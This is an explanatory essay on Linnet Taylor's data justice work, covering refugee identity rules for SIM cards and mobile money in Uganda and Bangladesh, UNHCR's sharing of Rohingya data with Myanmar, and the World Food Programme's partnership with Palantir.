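# Linnet Taylor on data, identification and exclusion in migration and humanitarian work

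## Taylor's idea of data justice and the problem of being visible

Linnet Taylor is a social scientist who studies what governments, companies and aid organisations do with digital data about people, especially those who cannot easily object. Much of her work concerns refugees and other migrants. An aid agency may hold a refugee's fingerprints, and a phone company may ask her for an identity document she does not have. A border authority may use phone signals to try to forecast where she and others will go next. Taylor uses the term "data justice" to mean fairness in how institutions make people visible, represent them and treat them through the digital data they produce.

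Taylor came to the subject from development studies. Her doctoral thesis was on international mobility, networks and the spread of information technology in Ghana. Tilburg University's *Linnet Taylor* page lists research posts at Oxford and then Amsterdam, where she worked on ethical rules for using big data in development policy. She joined Tilburg, in the Netherlands, in 2016 and became professor of international data governance there in 2021. The International Institute of Social Studies announced her move to Erasmus University, effective September 2026, in *Appointment of Professor Linnet Taylor as Chair in Global Digital Politics*.

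From 2018 to 2023 she led Global Data Justice, a project with money from the European Research Council, the EU's funder of frontier research. Aaron Martin, her most frequent co-author on refugees, worked on it as a postdoctoral researcher. The team did fieldwork in Kenya and Singapore. According to *Global data justice in the era of big data*, an entry in the EU's research project database, CORDIS, the team also followed how humanitarian organisations set their own guidelines and standards, mainly on identification, financial technology and mobile phones.

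Her publications that bear most directly on migrants and displaced people include:

- 2016: *No Place to Hide?*, on the ethics of tracking people's movements with mobile-phone data.
- 2020: Martin and Taylor, *Exclusion and inclusion in identification*, on the identity rules that refugees meet in Uganda and Bangladesh.
- 2021: Taylor, *Public Actors Without Public Values*, on technology firms that take over tasks of the state, the production of migration statistics among them.
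- 2022, in print 2023: Martin, Sharma and colleagues, *Digitisation and Sovereignty in Humanitarian Space*, a forum with Taylor among its ten authors, who suggest that digital technologies in migration settings might be "sovereignty experiments".

By 2021 she had also written with Fran Meissner about the EU's call for companies to make migration statistics out of big data. Her newest project, PublicLab, concerns digital experiments that firms and governments run on the public. The project's CORDIS summary does not mention refugees, but Taylor has long counted them among the subjects of such experiments. In Diggit Magazine's *Let's talk about big tech (no, not you)*, she wrote that experts and vendors try out identity systems, services and healthcare technology on 71 million refugees.

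### Being counted and being left alone

Taylor starts from a disagreement between two groups of researchers who, in her account, were not talking to each other. She described it in *Global Data Justice* (2019), an interview with Annika Richterich and Pablo Abend. Mobile phones became widespread in poorer countries around 2005, and people there began to leave digital records of their movements and transactions. Development researchers were enthusiastic because many of these people had no birth certificate, land title or bank account, and a government that could finally see their poverty might do something about it. Surveillance scholars, who had mostly studied rich countries, knew that authorities tend to misuse this kind of knowledge.

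Taylor thinks both camps have a point. Better counting matters for serving and representing people, she says, but it is also surveillance, which usually ends up being used for control. She objects to the double standard of people who dislike an intelligence agency collecting their own data in the name of protection but assume that the same practice only benefits the poor.

More data also doesn't guarantee that officials see people as they are. Researchers have estimated poverty from purchases of phone credit, and the integration of refugees from their patterns of movement. Taylor asks whether anyone has checked these proxies against the truth. She also asks what happens to the people the method identifies. If an analyst claims to find undocumented workers in phone records, most of what the authorities then do will not help those workers.

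Her favourite example is Aadhaar, India's population database and the world's largest to use biometrics, which are measurements of the body, such as fingerprints or iris scans, used to recognise people. The government promoted Aadhaar as a way to get welfare to the poor, but companies then began to use it for identity and credit checks. This is function creep, the use of data or a system for purposes beyond its original one. In 2018 India's Supreme Court ruled that firms could not demand details from these records, but it let the database stand. Taylor explains in *Global Data Justice*, an essay for computer scientists in Communications of the ACM, that many people were losing welfare they were owed because they had no official registration, and the court thought this a worse injustice than the commercial use of people's records.

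The judges let the counting continue but restricted who could exploit it. Refugees live with a similar bargain, usually with less recourse to a court. Martin and Taylor describe the humanitarian field as one "where both care and control are expected and neither is policed".

Much of that bargain now depends on documents. Legal identity is official recognition of a person by a state, with or without citizenship. A refugee card, for example, can prove who someone is to the host government without making her a national of any country. Martin and Taylor cite an estimate that a billion people have no official proof of identity. This can prevent them from getting a mobile number where SIM registration laws require proof of identity before a phone company activates one. No African country had such a law before 2006, but by January 2019 at least 150 countries worldwide had one. Know-your-customer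 (KYC) rules similarly require banks and mobile-money providers to check who their customers are. Each country's rules are based on recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body. Because aid agencies increasingly send cash to people's phones, a refugee without accepted papers can miss out on aid as well as a phone.

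### Why help and control arrive together

Martin and Taylor borrow their explanation from older social theory, taking the idea of legibility from the political scientist James Scott. A state cannot easily tax or feed people who do not appear in its records, so it gives them fixed names, numbers and categories that an official can read from a distance. An agency that scans the irises of everyone in a camp makes the residents legible to itself and to anyone who later obtains the file.

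Michel Foucault's biopower is power that works by looking after life. Authorities keep a population healthy, fed and productive, and in doing so subject it to precise rules and checks. Martin and Taylor's historical example is fingerprinting in colonial India. Officials in Bengal took pensioners' fingerprints to make sure nobody collected a pension twice, and the technique also became an indispensable tool of colonial rule. People subjected to such systems adapt to them. After a 1901 law in Punjab tied access to land to caste, some people manipulated their official caste to get land.

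David Lyon, a surveillance scholar, makes the same point more simply by placing all surveillance on a spectrum between care and control. A welfare database can direct money to people in need, but the same records can also help somebody find people with HIV in order to exclude them.

Taylor draws on the philosopher Nancy Fraser to explain why hiding would not solve the problem for refugees. In Fraser's theory, justice requires a fair distribution of resources, recognition of who people are and what they need, and representation in decisions about them. Recognition and representation both require some form of counting, whether by authorities or by the people themselves, because a group that no one has counted will struggle to show, for example, that it is short of food.

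Martin and Taylor call the risk of function creep, from identifying people to controlling them, "inevitable", based on earlier work in sociology and surveillance studies. But this does not show that such control will always follow. Their own comparison of Uganda, which loosened its rules for refugees, with Bangladesh, which kept them very tight, suggests that how an identity system is used depends a good deal on politics.

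### Three pillars, each with a way out

Taylor set out her framework in a 2017 article, *What Is Data Justice?* Its three pillars are visibility and invisibility, engagement and disengagement with technology, and antidiscrimination. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero (2022), in *Data justice*, read the framework as an attempt to keep both the right to be seen and the right to withdraw from a database.

Taylor holds that data should make people visible only where this is necessary for their well-being, and under a social contract they know about. They should be able to withdraw when visibility turns into exploitation. For example, a destitute family should be able to appear on a welfare register without becoming a sales prospect for every firm that can consult it.

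Engagement means that people should have access to technology that benefits them and should be able to choose not to use it without losing their rights. Taylor's example is an asylum seeker who can register only by giving biometrics to a private company. Such a person, she writes, "is not using data technologies so much as being used by them".

Antidiscrimination covers the ability to recognise and oppose bias in the use of data. If an agency uses purchases of phone credit to decide which households are poor, and the method overlooks people who share a phone, those people should be able to reject the classification. Taylor also gives governments a duty to prevent discrimination before anyone complains, so that protection does not depend entirely on people spotting the mistake. Refusal is weaker here than in the other two pillars, since people can hardly opt out of a judgement they do not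 know about.

Taylor includes refusal in her idea of data justice because consent means little when people cannot do without the service. Citizens used to give their details to the state knowingly and got something in return. Now companies act as intermediaries, collection is mostly invisible, and the old claims to legitimacy no longer fit. In the interview with Richterich and Abend, she therefore argues that if she cannot choose whether to deal with an institution, the interaction should not involve the commercial sale of her data. In *Socializing Data Value*, her colleagues de Souza and Martin (2021) likewise put the non-use of technology in the same framework as positive freedoms. By 2021 Taylor had gone further, arguing that where people can no longer opt out, companies may have to meet public-sector standards, because the alternative is domination.

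The freedom to withdraw is hard to apply to refugees, because UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, has a mandate to register them. Martin and Taylor ask whether a refugee may remove herself from its database or change the data it holds on her, but they don't answer the question.

Taylor calls data protection law "centrally important", but she thinks it is not enough to secure such rights. The law is meant to support markets in data as well as protect people, and she believes the markets get most of the political attention. Many countries have copied the European model without the means to enforce it, while data cross borders anyway. The law also does little about harm to groups. For example, a map of where a persecuted minority is sheltering may guide an attacker even though it contains no names.

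These objections rest on a more basic question of legitimacy, whether anyone should be running the system at all. One of Taylor's cases is a 2019 deal that let Amazon use material from Britain's National Health Service. The health department refused to publish the full contract, arguing that the public's interest lay largely in the sharing of personal data, which the withheld clauses did not concern. That reasoning leaves no room to ask whether Amazon should profit from a taxpayer-funded service. Taylor's argument here is about the scope of the law. She does not measure how often data protection succeeds or fails, so her argument leaves open what better enforcement could achieve.

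### Whose justice, and who is to claim it

According to *Advancing data justice research and practice interim report* (2025), the first wave of data justice research was done mostly within Anglo-European academic framings, both in choosing problems and in imagining remedies. Taylor has made a similar criticism of technology research in general, and her project went to Kenya and Singapore partly to hear other views. The criticism still has some force against her own work, since she draws on Scott, Foucault, Lyon and Fraser, who all wrote from Europe or North America. But she also draws on the Indian economist Amartya Sen, who judges a society by what people are actually able to do and be, and who wants them to settle what matters through public debate.

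In *'Rescuing' data justice?*, Dencik (2025) raises a more damaging objection, that policymakers, companies and campaigners have turned data justice into a matter of individual rights and market fixes rather than collective action. European data protection law focuses on the individual whose data is held, and corporate ethics programmes look for bias in datasets without questioning the business model. This neglects the power of one group over another, which Dencik would rather see collective bodies address. She cites research showing that workplaces with works councils or co-determination laws cope better with these technologies.

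Dencik criticizes what others have made of data justice. She does not single out Taylor's 2017 article, and she relies on work that she and Taylor wrote together. But her objection also applies to Taylor's framework. In 2022 Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero observed that some of the framework's pillars had been taken up in proposals such as data trusts, independent intermediaries that look after people's data for them. In 2025 Dencik discussed data trusts as part of the turn to individual rights. Withdrawing and refusing, as Taylor first described them, also sound like things a person does alone.

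She had part of an answer in 2019, when she was already wary of telling people to become responsible for their own data. She saw this as a distraction from weak regulation, and compared fixing injustices one at a time to a game of whack-a-mole. A fuller answer came in Taylor, de Souza and colleagues (2025), *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data*, which appeared some weeks before Dencik's article and so is not a reply to it. The 2025 paper turns the 2017 agenda into four benchmarks for institutions: public infrastructure and public goods, inclusiveness, contestability and accountability, and global responsibility. The team had first proposed these to the European Parliament in Lopez Solano, Martin and colleagues (2022), *Governing data*. In the 2025 paper they apply them to data trusts and other models, and ask whether each would really redistribute power.

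This moves much of the burden off the individual. It is less clear who would do the contesting in a refugee camp, where people generally have no vote in the host country and no works council to speak for them. Yet refugees sometimes refuse together, as Rohingya in Bangladesh did when UNHCR offered them identity cards that did not identify them as refugees or as Rohingya.

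## How identity rules let refugees in or shut them out

In an article published online in 2020 and in print in 2021, Martin and Taylor compared Uganda and Bangladesh to find out how identity rules affect refugees' access to phones and money. At the end of 2019 Uganda hosted more than 1.38 million refugees and asylum seekers, mainly from South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Bangladesh hosted over 900,000 refugees, most of them Rohingya, a minority whom Myanmar does not recognise as citizens. Both governments wanted refugees to rely less on the state, but Uganda had joined the 1951 Refugee Convention and Bangladesh had not.

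During 2018 and 2019 the two researchers collected laws, policies and press reports on SIM registration and KYC rules in both countries. In October 2019 a member of their team held a dozen focus groups with refugees in Ugandan towns and rural areas. The team member took notes but did not record the sessions, because the participants were vulnerable and the topic was sensitive. The researchers also interviewed specialists in innovation and data regulation at aid agencies.

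The team planned to visit the Rohingya camps in a later phase of the study, but the pandemic stopped travel, so the Bangladesh half relies on documents and interviews. In Uganda, UNHCR's Innovation Service helped the team get into the refugee sites, although UNHCR is one of the organisations whose power the article examines. The article quotes no refugees directly, and it is a better guide to the rules than to how refugees lived with them.

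### A refugee without a card

Suppose a woman from South Sudan reached Uganda in 2017 and tried to buy a SIM card in early 2019. The Uganda Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, required citizens to show a national ID card, foreign visitors a passport and refugees a refugee ID card. She had no refugee ID card because the Office of the Prime Minister, which handles refugee affairs, had a backlog and had not issued cards to most displaced people since 2016. She did have an attestation letter from the same office, with photographs and details of her whole family, but the shop could not accept it.

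Phone companies had good reason to be strict about registration. In 2015 Nigeria's regulator fined MTN, a South African operator, $5.2 billion for failing to cut off numbers that weren't properly registered. Uganda's regulator threatened in 2018 to revoke operators' licences and briefly banned all SIM sales.

She could not get mobile money either. Under guidelines from 2013, people could open an account with a letter from the local administration. By 2017 the authorities required the same documents for mobile money as for a SIM card, so one missing document kept her from getting either. She could have asked somebody with accepted papers to register a SIM for her, as many refugees did, but UNHCR warned that the legal owner of the number might later demand a fee for letting the refugee keep using it.

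On 13 August 2019 the regulator changed the rule to let phone companies consider an attestation letter if a refugee had no valid card, as UNHCR announced at the time. UNHCR had lobbied for this with the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, which describes the campaign in *Uganda*. The woman could now use the letter she already had to register a number in her own name, and people in the industry expected mobile money to follow.

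The new rule lasted less than two months. In Daily Monitor's *Scam rocks SIM card registration* (7 October), a reporter described giving a false name and date of birth to fraudsters, who printed a refugee card with a Congolese name and used it to register SIM cards with two operators, MTN and Airtel. The regulator responded by ordering companies to stop accepting either refugee document for SIM registration, according to New Vision's *UCC suspends SIM card registration for refugees* (2019). The fraudsters had forged a card, not a letter, but if the woman had not yet been to the shop, her genuine letter was useless again. The Prime Minister's Office, which issued both documents, protested that nobody had consulted it, according to Daily Monitor's *SIM card scam OPM protests ban on refugee IDs* (2019).

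### UNHCR as identity broker

The regulator wanted a better check before it let refugees register again. Under the plan Martin and Taylor describe, a phone company's agent would look up the refugee's letter in UNHCR's registration system, or a copy of that system, and sell her the SIM only if the record confirmed the letter was valid. In January 2020 UNHCR wrote that it was helping to set up a live link that would check biometrics as well as documents.

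This would make UNHCR an identity broker, vouching for people to companies that want to know who their customers are. More refugees would get phones and mobile money, as the two researchers acknowledge. But refugees had given UNHCR their details to get protection, and those details would now serve a commercial purpose too. UNHCR could also shut people out by accident. If a clerk had recorded the woman's details wrongly, the mistake might now leave her without a phone line. UNHCR's own assessment recommended that it sign a data-sharing agreement with the regulator and the Prime Minister's Office before the link went live.

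Refugees in Uganda have since regained access. UNHCR (2025) reported that by August 2025 they could get a SIM card or mobile money with either the card or the letter, and that most of them had a phone. It also reported that problems with the API, a software link that lets one system query another, were affecting the issue of SIM cards. UNHCR does not say which systems the API connects, but this kind of failure is to be expected when a sale depends on somebody else's database.

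The letter matters because many refugees have no other document. In Uganda, everyone gets a letter on registration. Every recognised refugee is also legally entitled to a card, but only 44 per cent had one in June 2020, the most recent figure in UNHCR (2026). Elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa, companies often reject asylum-seekers' temporary papers. In *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for Financial Inclusion of Refugees and Asylum-seekers*, a set of regional studies for UNHCR, Pistelli and Silva Afonso (2026) call SIM registration a "critical gateway" to mobile money in the region.

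An accepted document has given refugees access to phone services, but their access to banks is much worse, and the document has done little to help them get credit. Private firms mostly ask the Prime Minister's Office to confirm that a refugee's card is genuine. Most banks will not lend even to refugees who meet their requirements, because they expect refugees to move away.

### Bangladesh's ban

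In Bangladesh, a customer needs a national ID card or passport to register a SIM, plus fingerprints that match a national database. Most Rohingya have neither document. A better document would not have been enough, because the regulator also reportedly banned the sale of SIM cards to Rohingya, and police arrested people who sold them cards or handsets. Bangladesh's central bank had indicated that the card from UNHCR's registration exercise would satisfy know-your-customer (KYC) rules for bank accounts, but refugees could not use it to open one because the government did not allow them legal access to cash.

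Many refugees got phones anyway, often with the help of local residents. In September 2019 the regulator ordered operators to stop all sales to Rohingya and to weaken or shut down the mobile networks available in the camps. In the meantime it asked operators to suspend data services from 5 p.m. to 5 a.m., leaving only basic calls, according to Inquirer's *Bangladesh bans cellphone services in Rohingya camps*. A police spokesman defended the order, saying refugees used phones to traffic drugs. In Frontier Myanmar's *Bangladesh bans mobile phone access in Rohingya camps*, a Rohingya leader said that many families live on money from relatives abroad and learn by phone that it has been sent.

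A phone company can single out Rohingya customers when it sells SIM cards, but not easily when it weakens a signal. The signal restrictions therefore also affected Bangladeshis living near the camps, aid workers, and anyone elsewhere who needed to reach them. Connectivity was still severely limited in June 2020, during the pandemic.

### Why the Rohingya objected to the smart cards

UNHCR began registering Rohingya refugees with biometric "smart cards" in 2018, and many of them objected. Myanmar had long pressed Rohingya to accept identity cards that excluded them from full citizenship, and it had made those cards a condition of return, so the refugees cared a great deal about what they would be called on another card.

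The card left out the word "refugee" because Bangladesh resisted granting formal refugee status, which would make it harder to send people back. It left out "Rohingya" because UNHCR does not usually identify refugees by ethnic group. The Rohingya wanted both words on the card to support their claim that they were people from Myanmar who had fled to Bangladesh, not Bengalis trying to enter Myanmar. They also had reason to worry about the records behind the card, since Bangladesh later passed data on them to Myanmar, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) describes.

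In 2025, some 300 to 400 families in two older camps lost food aid and other essential services after refusing to take part in a biometric registration drive, according to The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025). Many of the families had been there since the early 1990s.

### Identification without rights

Taylor and Hellen Mukiri-Smith, a doctoral researcher at Tilburg, also use the smart cards as an example in their blog post *Global Data Justice: framing the (mis)fit between statelessness and technology*. They argue that giving someone an ID does not in itself give her rights. In their view, governments provide protection, services and basic rights through citizenship, which people win in political struggles. They are replying to ID2020, a coalition that promotes digital identity worldwide, which had presented identification as a route to all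 three.

People can be stateless because a law discriminates against them, and registering them does not change that law. Identity papers also do not always protect the people who hold them. In 2013 the Dominican Republic's constitutional court took away the nationality of people of Haitian descent who held birth records, identity cards and passports, because it said officials had issued these improperly. In Kenya, members of the Nubian minority can hold an identity card that does not by itself prove they are citizens.

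The argument also applies to self-sovereign identity, in which a person proves who she is through a database that no state runs, sometimes built on a blockchain. Taylor and Mukiri-Smith accept that this might help a refugee open a bank account or find work online. But without citizenship, they write, it is "just a ticket to the global gig economy", because it does not oblige any country to let her stay.

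A defender of digital identity could answer that a refugee may wait decades for citizenship and needs to be paid in the meantime. *Digital identity for development*, the editorial of the journal issue that included Martin and Taylor's study, sets out this more hopeful view, in which digital registration lets governments and aid agencies see even stateless people as holders of rights. The editorial then questions that view.

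Who is right depends on what is keeping the person out. In Uganda, the problem was largely one of proof, and accepting the letter solved much of it. Proof was not the main problem in Bangladesh, where 100 per cent of refugees had legally recognised identity documents in 2025, according to UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Bangladesh* (2026). Pistelli and Silva Afonso's June 2026 volume on Asia found that refugees there still could not open a bank or mobile-money account, or register a SIM in their own names. Banks do not accept UNHCR's documents for know-your-customer (KYC) checks, although the central bank had once indicated otherwise. Refugees cannot even file a police report about a lost document, because they lack the required identification, according to UNHCR's *Quarterly Protection & Solutions Report* (2026).

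### Legal SIM cards for a few

On 10 November 2025 Bangladesh began giving legal SIM cards to Rohingya adults. The first phase was for 10,000 cards, Prothom Alo reported in *10,000 Rohingyas to receive SIM cards, 100 get them on first day* (2025). The country had about 1.19 million refugees by March 2026, so that is fewer than one card for every hundred refugees. The refugee commissioner promised to block all illegal SIMs, and officials hoped that closer monitoring would reduce crime. But Billah (2026) reported in *Online gambling traps Rohingya in cycle of debt, crime* that in September 2026 some people in the camps were still using locally obtained national ID cards and SIMs to pay for online gambling.

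The ban is still law. The new cards are corporate SIMs, which carry the refugee's name but are registered under a government authority's identification number. UNHCR checks each person's biometrics when it hands over the card, so it now vouches for phone users in Bangladesh too. Refugees still cannot use mobile money, though UNHCR and its partners planned a "regulatory sandbox", a trial under relaxed rules, for refugee volunteers in 2026.

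This bears out most of what Martin and Taylor argued. Refugees had been in the joint database for years but got legal SIM cards only when the government changed its mind. The database did help after that, which fits the researchers' view that such records are necessary but not sufficient for inclusion. They had also warned that using the Ugandan approach with the Rohingya would expose the refugees to companies and state agencies, with unpredictable results. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* uses legal SIM cards as the practical example of what refugees will gain from a new system that gives several government bodies, including the telecoms regulator, access to their data. Refugees who refuse may lose their registration and therefore their aid.

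### What a just ID would need

Martin and Taylor argue that a just ID gives refugees more entitlements and security without exposing them to systems that rate or assess them. It also does not define anyone permanently, so a refugee who becomes a citizen, or returns home as one, should not lose opportunities because of her old record. The ID should not depend on the goodwill or finances of companies and nonprofits. Final authority over it has to rest with a state, or with an international organisation that can stand in for one.

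Uganda does fairly well on entitlements, since refugees need only one letter to get a phone and mobile money. It did badly on security in 2019, when other people's forgeries led to everyone's access being suspended. Bangladesh has added one entitlement for a small group, but the authority registered as the holder of the numbers could presumably cancel them.

The researchers feared that agencies or companies might use humanitarian databases to judge creditworthiness or risk, but they give no example of this from either country. Ugandan banks already treat refugees as bad risks, but to do so they only need to know that a customer is a refugee.

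The test of independence is harder to apply because the article does not settle whether UNHCR counts as a nonprofit whose goodwill should not matter or as a stand-in for a state. UNHCR's finances are certainly a concern. In early 2026 it reported that funding cuts had reduced staffing by about 30 per cent across its own operation in Bangladesh and those of its partners.

Any special ID for refugees also identifies them as refugees. Martin and Taylor find it hard to imagine a system that avoids this, although they think singling refugees out goes against the spirit of the Refugee Convention, under which refugees should have access to services much as other residents do. Phone companies in Bangladesh have given Rohingya their own series of numbers, so people may be able to tell from a number alone that its user is a refugee. An earlier plan, described in Rohingya Khobor's *Bangladesh to supply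 its national SIMs to refugees*, would also have stopped the cards from working outside the camps.

Special IDs can also be unfair to local people, if refugees get a document that their poor neighbours lack. In Bangladesh, some neighbours registered as refugees to get aid, and this is now causing them problems. Mizanur Rahman, a 21-year-old Bangladeshi, was a child in 2017 when his father put the family on the refugee register. In July 2026 he applied for a passport so that he could work in Saudi Arabia. His national ID was in order, but the government had linked the Rohingya database to the national ID server, and his fingerprints matched a refugee record. The passport office turned him away. Around 1,000 people have applied to have their names removed from the register, according to Prothom Alo's *Bangladeshi Mizanur faces passport complications after registering at refugee camp for relief*.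 A Rohingya who one day gained citizenship might well find it even harder to get off the register than a citizen like Rahman who already has a national ID.

Martin and Taylor consider two ways to avoid a separate refugee ID. Governments could drop identity checks for SIM cards and payments, but the researchers think this is increasingly unlikely. Or a region could give everyone the same kind of ID. West African states have a project like this, funded by the World Bank, that would include refugees. But those states already allow free movement across their borders, and the researchers doubt that a shared ID would work in places without such ties. Bangladesh would be an especially hard case because it is trying to keep Rohingya off its voter rolls and out of its passport system.

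## What happens to refugees' data once agencies hold it

Mizanur Rahman could not get a passport because Bangladesh had connected its refugee records to its national ID server. Rohingya refugees have more to fear from this kind of reuse, since Bangladesh has also sent their records to Myanmar, the country they fled.

### The records that went to Myanmar

By 2021 Bangladesh had given Myanmar the names of at least 830,000 Rohingya, along with biometric and other details, so that Myanmar could decide whom to let back in. The data came from a registration that Bangladesh ran jointly with UNHCR. Human Rights Watch, which documented the transfer in June 2021, reported that Myanmar had agreed to take about 42,000 people.

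Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees about how they had registered. All but one said UNHCR staff had told them they needed to register to get aid and had not mentioned Myanmar. The refugees' receipts, which were only in English, recorded whether they had agreed to share their data with Myanmar. Three of the 24 could read English. Some refugees whom Myanmar had cleared for return hid in other camps because they feared Bangladesh would send them back.

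UNHCR denied any wrongdoing. It said its staff had explained what the data was for, asked separately about sharing it with Myanmar, and made clear that people would get their cards even if they said no.

Twenty-four interviews are too few to show how often staff skipped the explanation in an exercise that covered hundreds of thousands of people, but they do suggest that a ticked box is poor evidence of agreement. Even if UNHCR's account is right, a refugee had to believe she could safely say no to the same people who issued her aid card.

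### Why consent does not settle it for Taylor

Taylor had published a more general argument about consent that January, in *Public Actors Without Public Values*, where she treats humanitarian aid as a hard case.

Taylor's example of what can go wrong is from South Africa, where the government hired a company called Cash Paymaster Services to pay out welfare grants. The company became the only provider because it had the technical capacity for electronic transfers and biometric checks. It then used the data it gathered to create a marketplace where its sister companies could sell things to grant recipients and take payment directly from their welfare accounts. A court case established that the company had engaged in corrupt practices, but it kept the contract because the grants might otherwise have stopped. Taylor sees this as domination in the political theorist Frank Lovett's sense, because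 the company had far more power than the recipients, they depended on it, and it could treat them arbitrarily.

Taylor argues that people who need aid are similarly dependent, because they cannot realistically refuse the system that distributes food or shelter and have no say in how agencies design it. A citizen in this position might be able to sue, but international aid organisations have legal privileges and immunities that protect them from most challenges. Taylor imagines a Syrian refugee in Lebanon who wants to defend herself against an agency's data analysis. She would first have to find out what an American contractor was doing with her data, then bring a claim against either the contractor or the legally immune agency. Either way she would have to go through Lebanon, whose data protection law is designed to promote commerce.

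The contractor remains a business and does not adopt the humanitarian mission on which the agency's immunity is based. Taylor quotes Anna Kondakhchyan of the Cash Learning Partnership, a cash aid network, who asked what agencies should do if a partner uses people's information to sell them things or to refuse them services. Taylor reasons that if the agency cannot rule this out, it cannot tell people what they are agreeing to, so their consent is not informed.

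She also uses the philosopher Jean Hampton's distinction between "endorsement consent", which people give when they think an authority is morally justified, and "convention consent", which they give when they go along with it because they see no reasonable alternative. A hungry person who puts her finger on a scanner gives at most convention consent. Taylor concludes that the relationship is inevitably one of domination, and that everyone who runs the system, including companies, has to show some other source of legitimacy. A humanitarian mission might provide it, but a business case cannot, and a company cannot rely on the agency's mission for its own legitimacy.

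"Inevitably" seems too strong. Taylor's definition of domination requires both arbitrary power and the lack of a way out. If a refugee could take an agency to an independent tribunal with the power to overrule it, the agency's power over her would be less arbitrary, even though she still could not refuse registration. The domination therefore depends largely on the agencies' immunity, which agencies and states could change.

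Taylor argues that companies handling data for agencies raise a question of political legitimacy that suppliers of trucks and tents do not, because data gives them a different kind of power. They can learn from the data, become hard to replace and move into new fields at will. She points out that Palantir, an American data analytics company, could go from predictive policing to planning aid logistics for 92 million people.

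Another option is to make the agency fully responsible. Taylor reads the Signal Code, a set of humanitarian data standards from 2018, as doing this, because its standards apply equally to agencies no matter whose technology they use. This is simpler than testing every supplier, but it helps refugees only if somebody can enforce the standards against the agency.

### Five questions for Palantir

To make companies more accountable, Taylor adapts five questions that the British politician Tony Benn used to ask powerful people, the last of which was "how can we get rid of you?" In her version, a company working in public life should have to say how its technology affects people at scale, whether a stated purpose limits what it does, whether it is accountable for those effects, whether the public can see and contest its contracts, and whether its involvement will end. Taylor does not apply the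 questions one by one to Palantir's work for the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, but enough is publicly known about that partnership to try answering them.

Palantir's largest customers include the US military, intelligence agencies and immigration enforcement, according to the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Drop Palantir* (2026), an open letter from campaigners. WFP ran a pilot with the company in 2017 and in 2019 accepted a free agreement reportedly worth about $45 million. Palantir's software now underlies a system called DOTS, which WFP uses across most of its logistics.

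When WFP announced the partnership, it was assisting some 90 million people in about 80 countries, and it argued that even small gains in efficiency could save a great deal of money. DOTS records what food WFP moves, by what route, who carries it and where people receive it. Jean-Martin Bauer, a WFP director, has said that no personal data about aid recipients goes through Palantir's software. But Tech for Bad, a group that investigated the partnership in June 2026, found that WFP's own reporting lists DOTS among the applications used with SCOPE, the database of aid recipients, for "data reconciliation".

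Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership*, which summarises Tech for Bad's report, describes the recipients' data as aggregate. If it is, Bauer may be right, and the campaigners may still have reason to worry. A count of the rations delivered to one camp contains nobody's name, but an army could learn from it roughly how many people live there and which road their food comes by. Taylor's objection to the British health service's deal with Amazon, that the public's interest goes beyond personal data, applies here too. The campaigners acknowledge that they have no proof that anyone has used WFP's data to restrict people's access to food.

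WFP's stated purpose is to deliver aid more efficiently, but it is unclear whether this purpose limits what Palantir can do with the data. A 2020 legal audit reportedly flagged contract wording that let the company "utilise data for performance improvement", which might allow it to improve products it sells to other customers, including armies.

WFP's inspectors examined the partnership in an August 2025 audit, which became public only because somebody leaked it. They rated the failures in privacy and risk management "high priority" and found that WFP had not adequately dealt with concerns raised since the partnership began.

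The contract is still secret. Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP re* (2019) had already criticized WFP for citing "checks and balances" without releasing documents that would let outsiders verify them. Journalists have used freedom of information laws to get details of Palantir's deals with governments, but the UN has no equivalent obligation to disclose.

The partnership has time limits, but WFP has renewed it for another five years, and the 2025 auditors found no "clearly defined exit strategy". The campaigners date the renewal to July 2026, although Kimery (2026), in *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks*, still described WFP on 10 August as preparing for it. The Global Digital Justice Forum adds, in the campaign's October version of the letter, that WFP is about to lead supply-chain reforms across the UN, so more agencies could come to depend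 on the same software.

In *Undoing Platform Humanitarianism*, an article reproduced by the Living Library, Aaron Martin and Quito Tsui take the partnership's survival as a sign that objections from the public and from within the sector cannot stop such deals. The partnership has lasted through seven years of criticism, though one case is not enough to show that this is true in general.

WFP's supporters would say that this leaves out the people who get food because the logistics work. In *WFP and Palantir partner to tackle COVID-19 and world hunger*, an article for the agency, Matak credits Palantir with helping WFP reach vulnerable people faster when the pandemic disrupted transport. Robert Kirkpatrick, then director of the UN's data innovation initiative Global Pulse, said in Devex's *For humanitarian orgs, a fine line between data misuse and missed use* that he wanted a public debate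 about where to draw the line "between misuse and missed use". An agency that refuses a useful tool can also harm people. Taylor's five questions allow for this, since a company could in principle answer them all well. But it is hard to hold the debate Kirkpatrick wanted while the contract is secret.

### Who holds power in humanitarian space

Taylor discussed Palantir again in 2022, when she wrote the introduction to the forum on digital sovereignty with Martin, Gargi Sharma, Siddharth Peter de Souza and Boudewijn van Eerd. They worry less about individual refugees than about the independence of humanitarian agencies. These agencies promise not to take sides, but Palantir's chief executive had said the company's core mission was to make "the West, especially America, the strongest in the world". Martin and colleagues report that the governments of countries where WFP works were concerned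 that a company with such ties could see so much about their food supply.

The introduction sets this beside two other disputes from 2019. In one, Facebook announced a digital currency called Libra, with partners that included the aid organisation Mercy Corps, and presented it as a way to help people without access to finance. Regulators around the world objected, partly because they thought a private currency would intrude on the state's control of money. Facebook scaled the project back and quietly abandoned it in early 2022. Governments could stop a technology company when their own power was at stake, and nobody had to consult the poor people Facebook had said the currency would help.

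In Yemen, WFP wanted to register aid recipients with biometrics to prevent fraud. The Houthis, the armed movement that governs part of the country, refused, calling biometric registration a threat to national security and part of an intelligence operation. WFP then suspended food aid in parts of the country, arguing that "the integrity of our operation is under threat". According to the introduction, this was the first time a humanitarian organisation had withdrawn aid because of local resistance to a digital technology. The two sides eventually compromised on the design of the system.

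Martin and colleagues note that the Houthis' refusal was not really about protecting recipients' data. WFP had a serious reason to want to know who was getting its food, but the people who went without it were not the ones who had refused.

The introduction uses the political theorist Steven Lukes's distinction between "power over" and "power to". It argues that agencies should control their own technology so that they have the power to serve people in crises, and should avoid technology that merely gives them or their contractors more power over those people. The two can be hard to separate. In Yemen, the same fingerprint check that might let WFP get a stolen ration to the right family also let it set a condition for feeding anyone.

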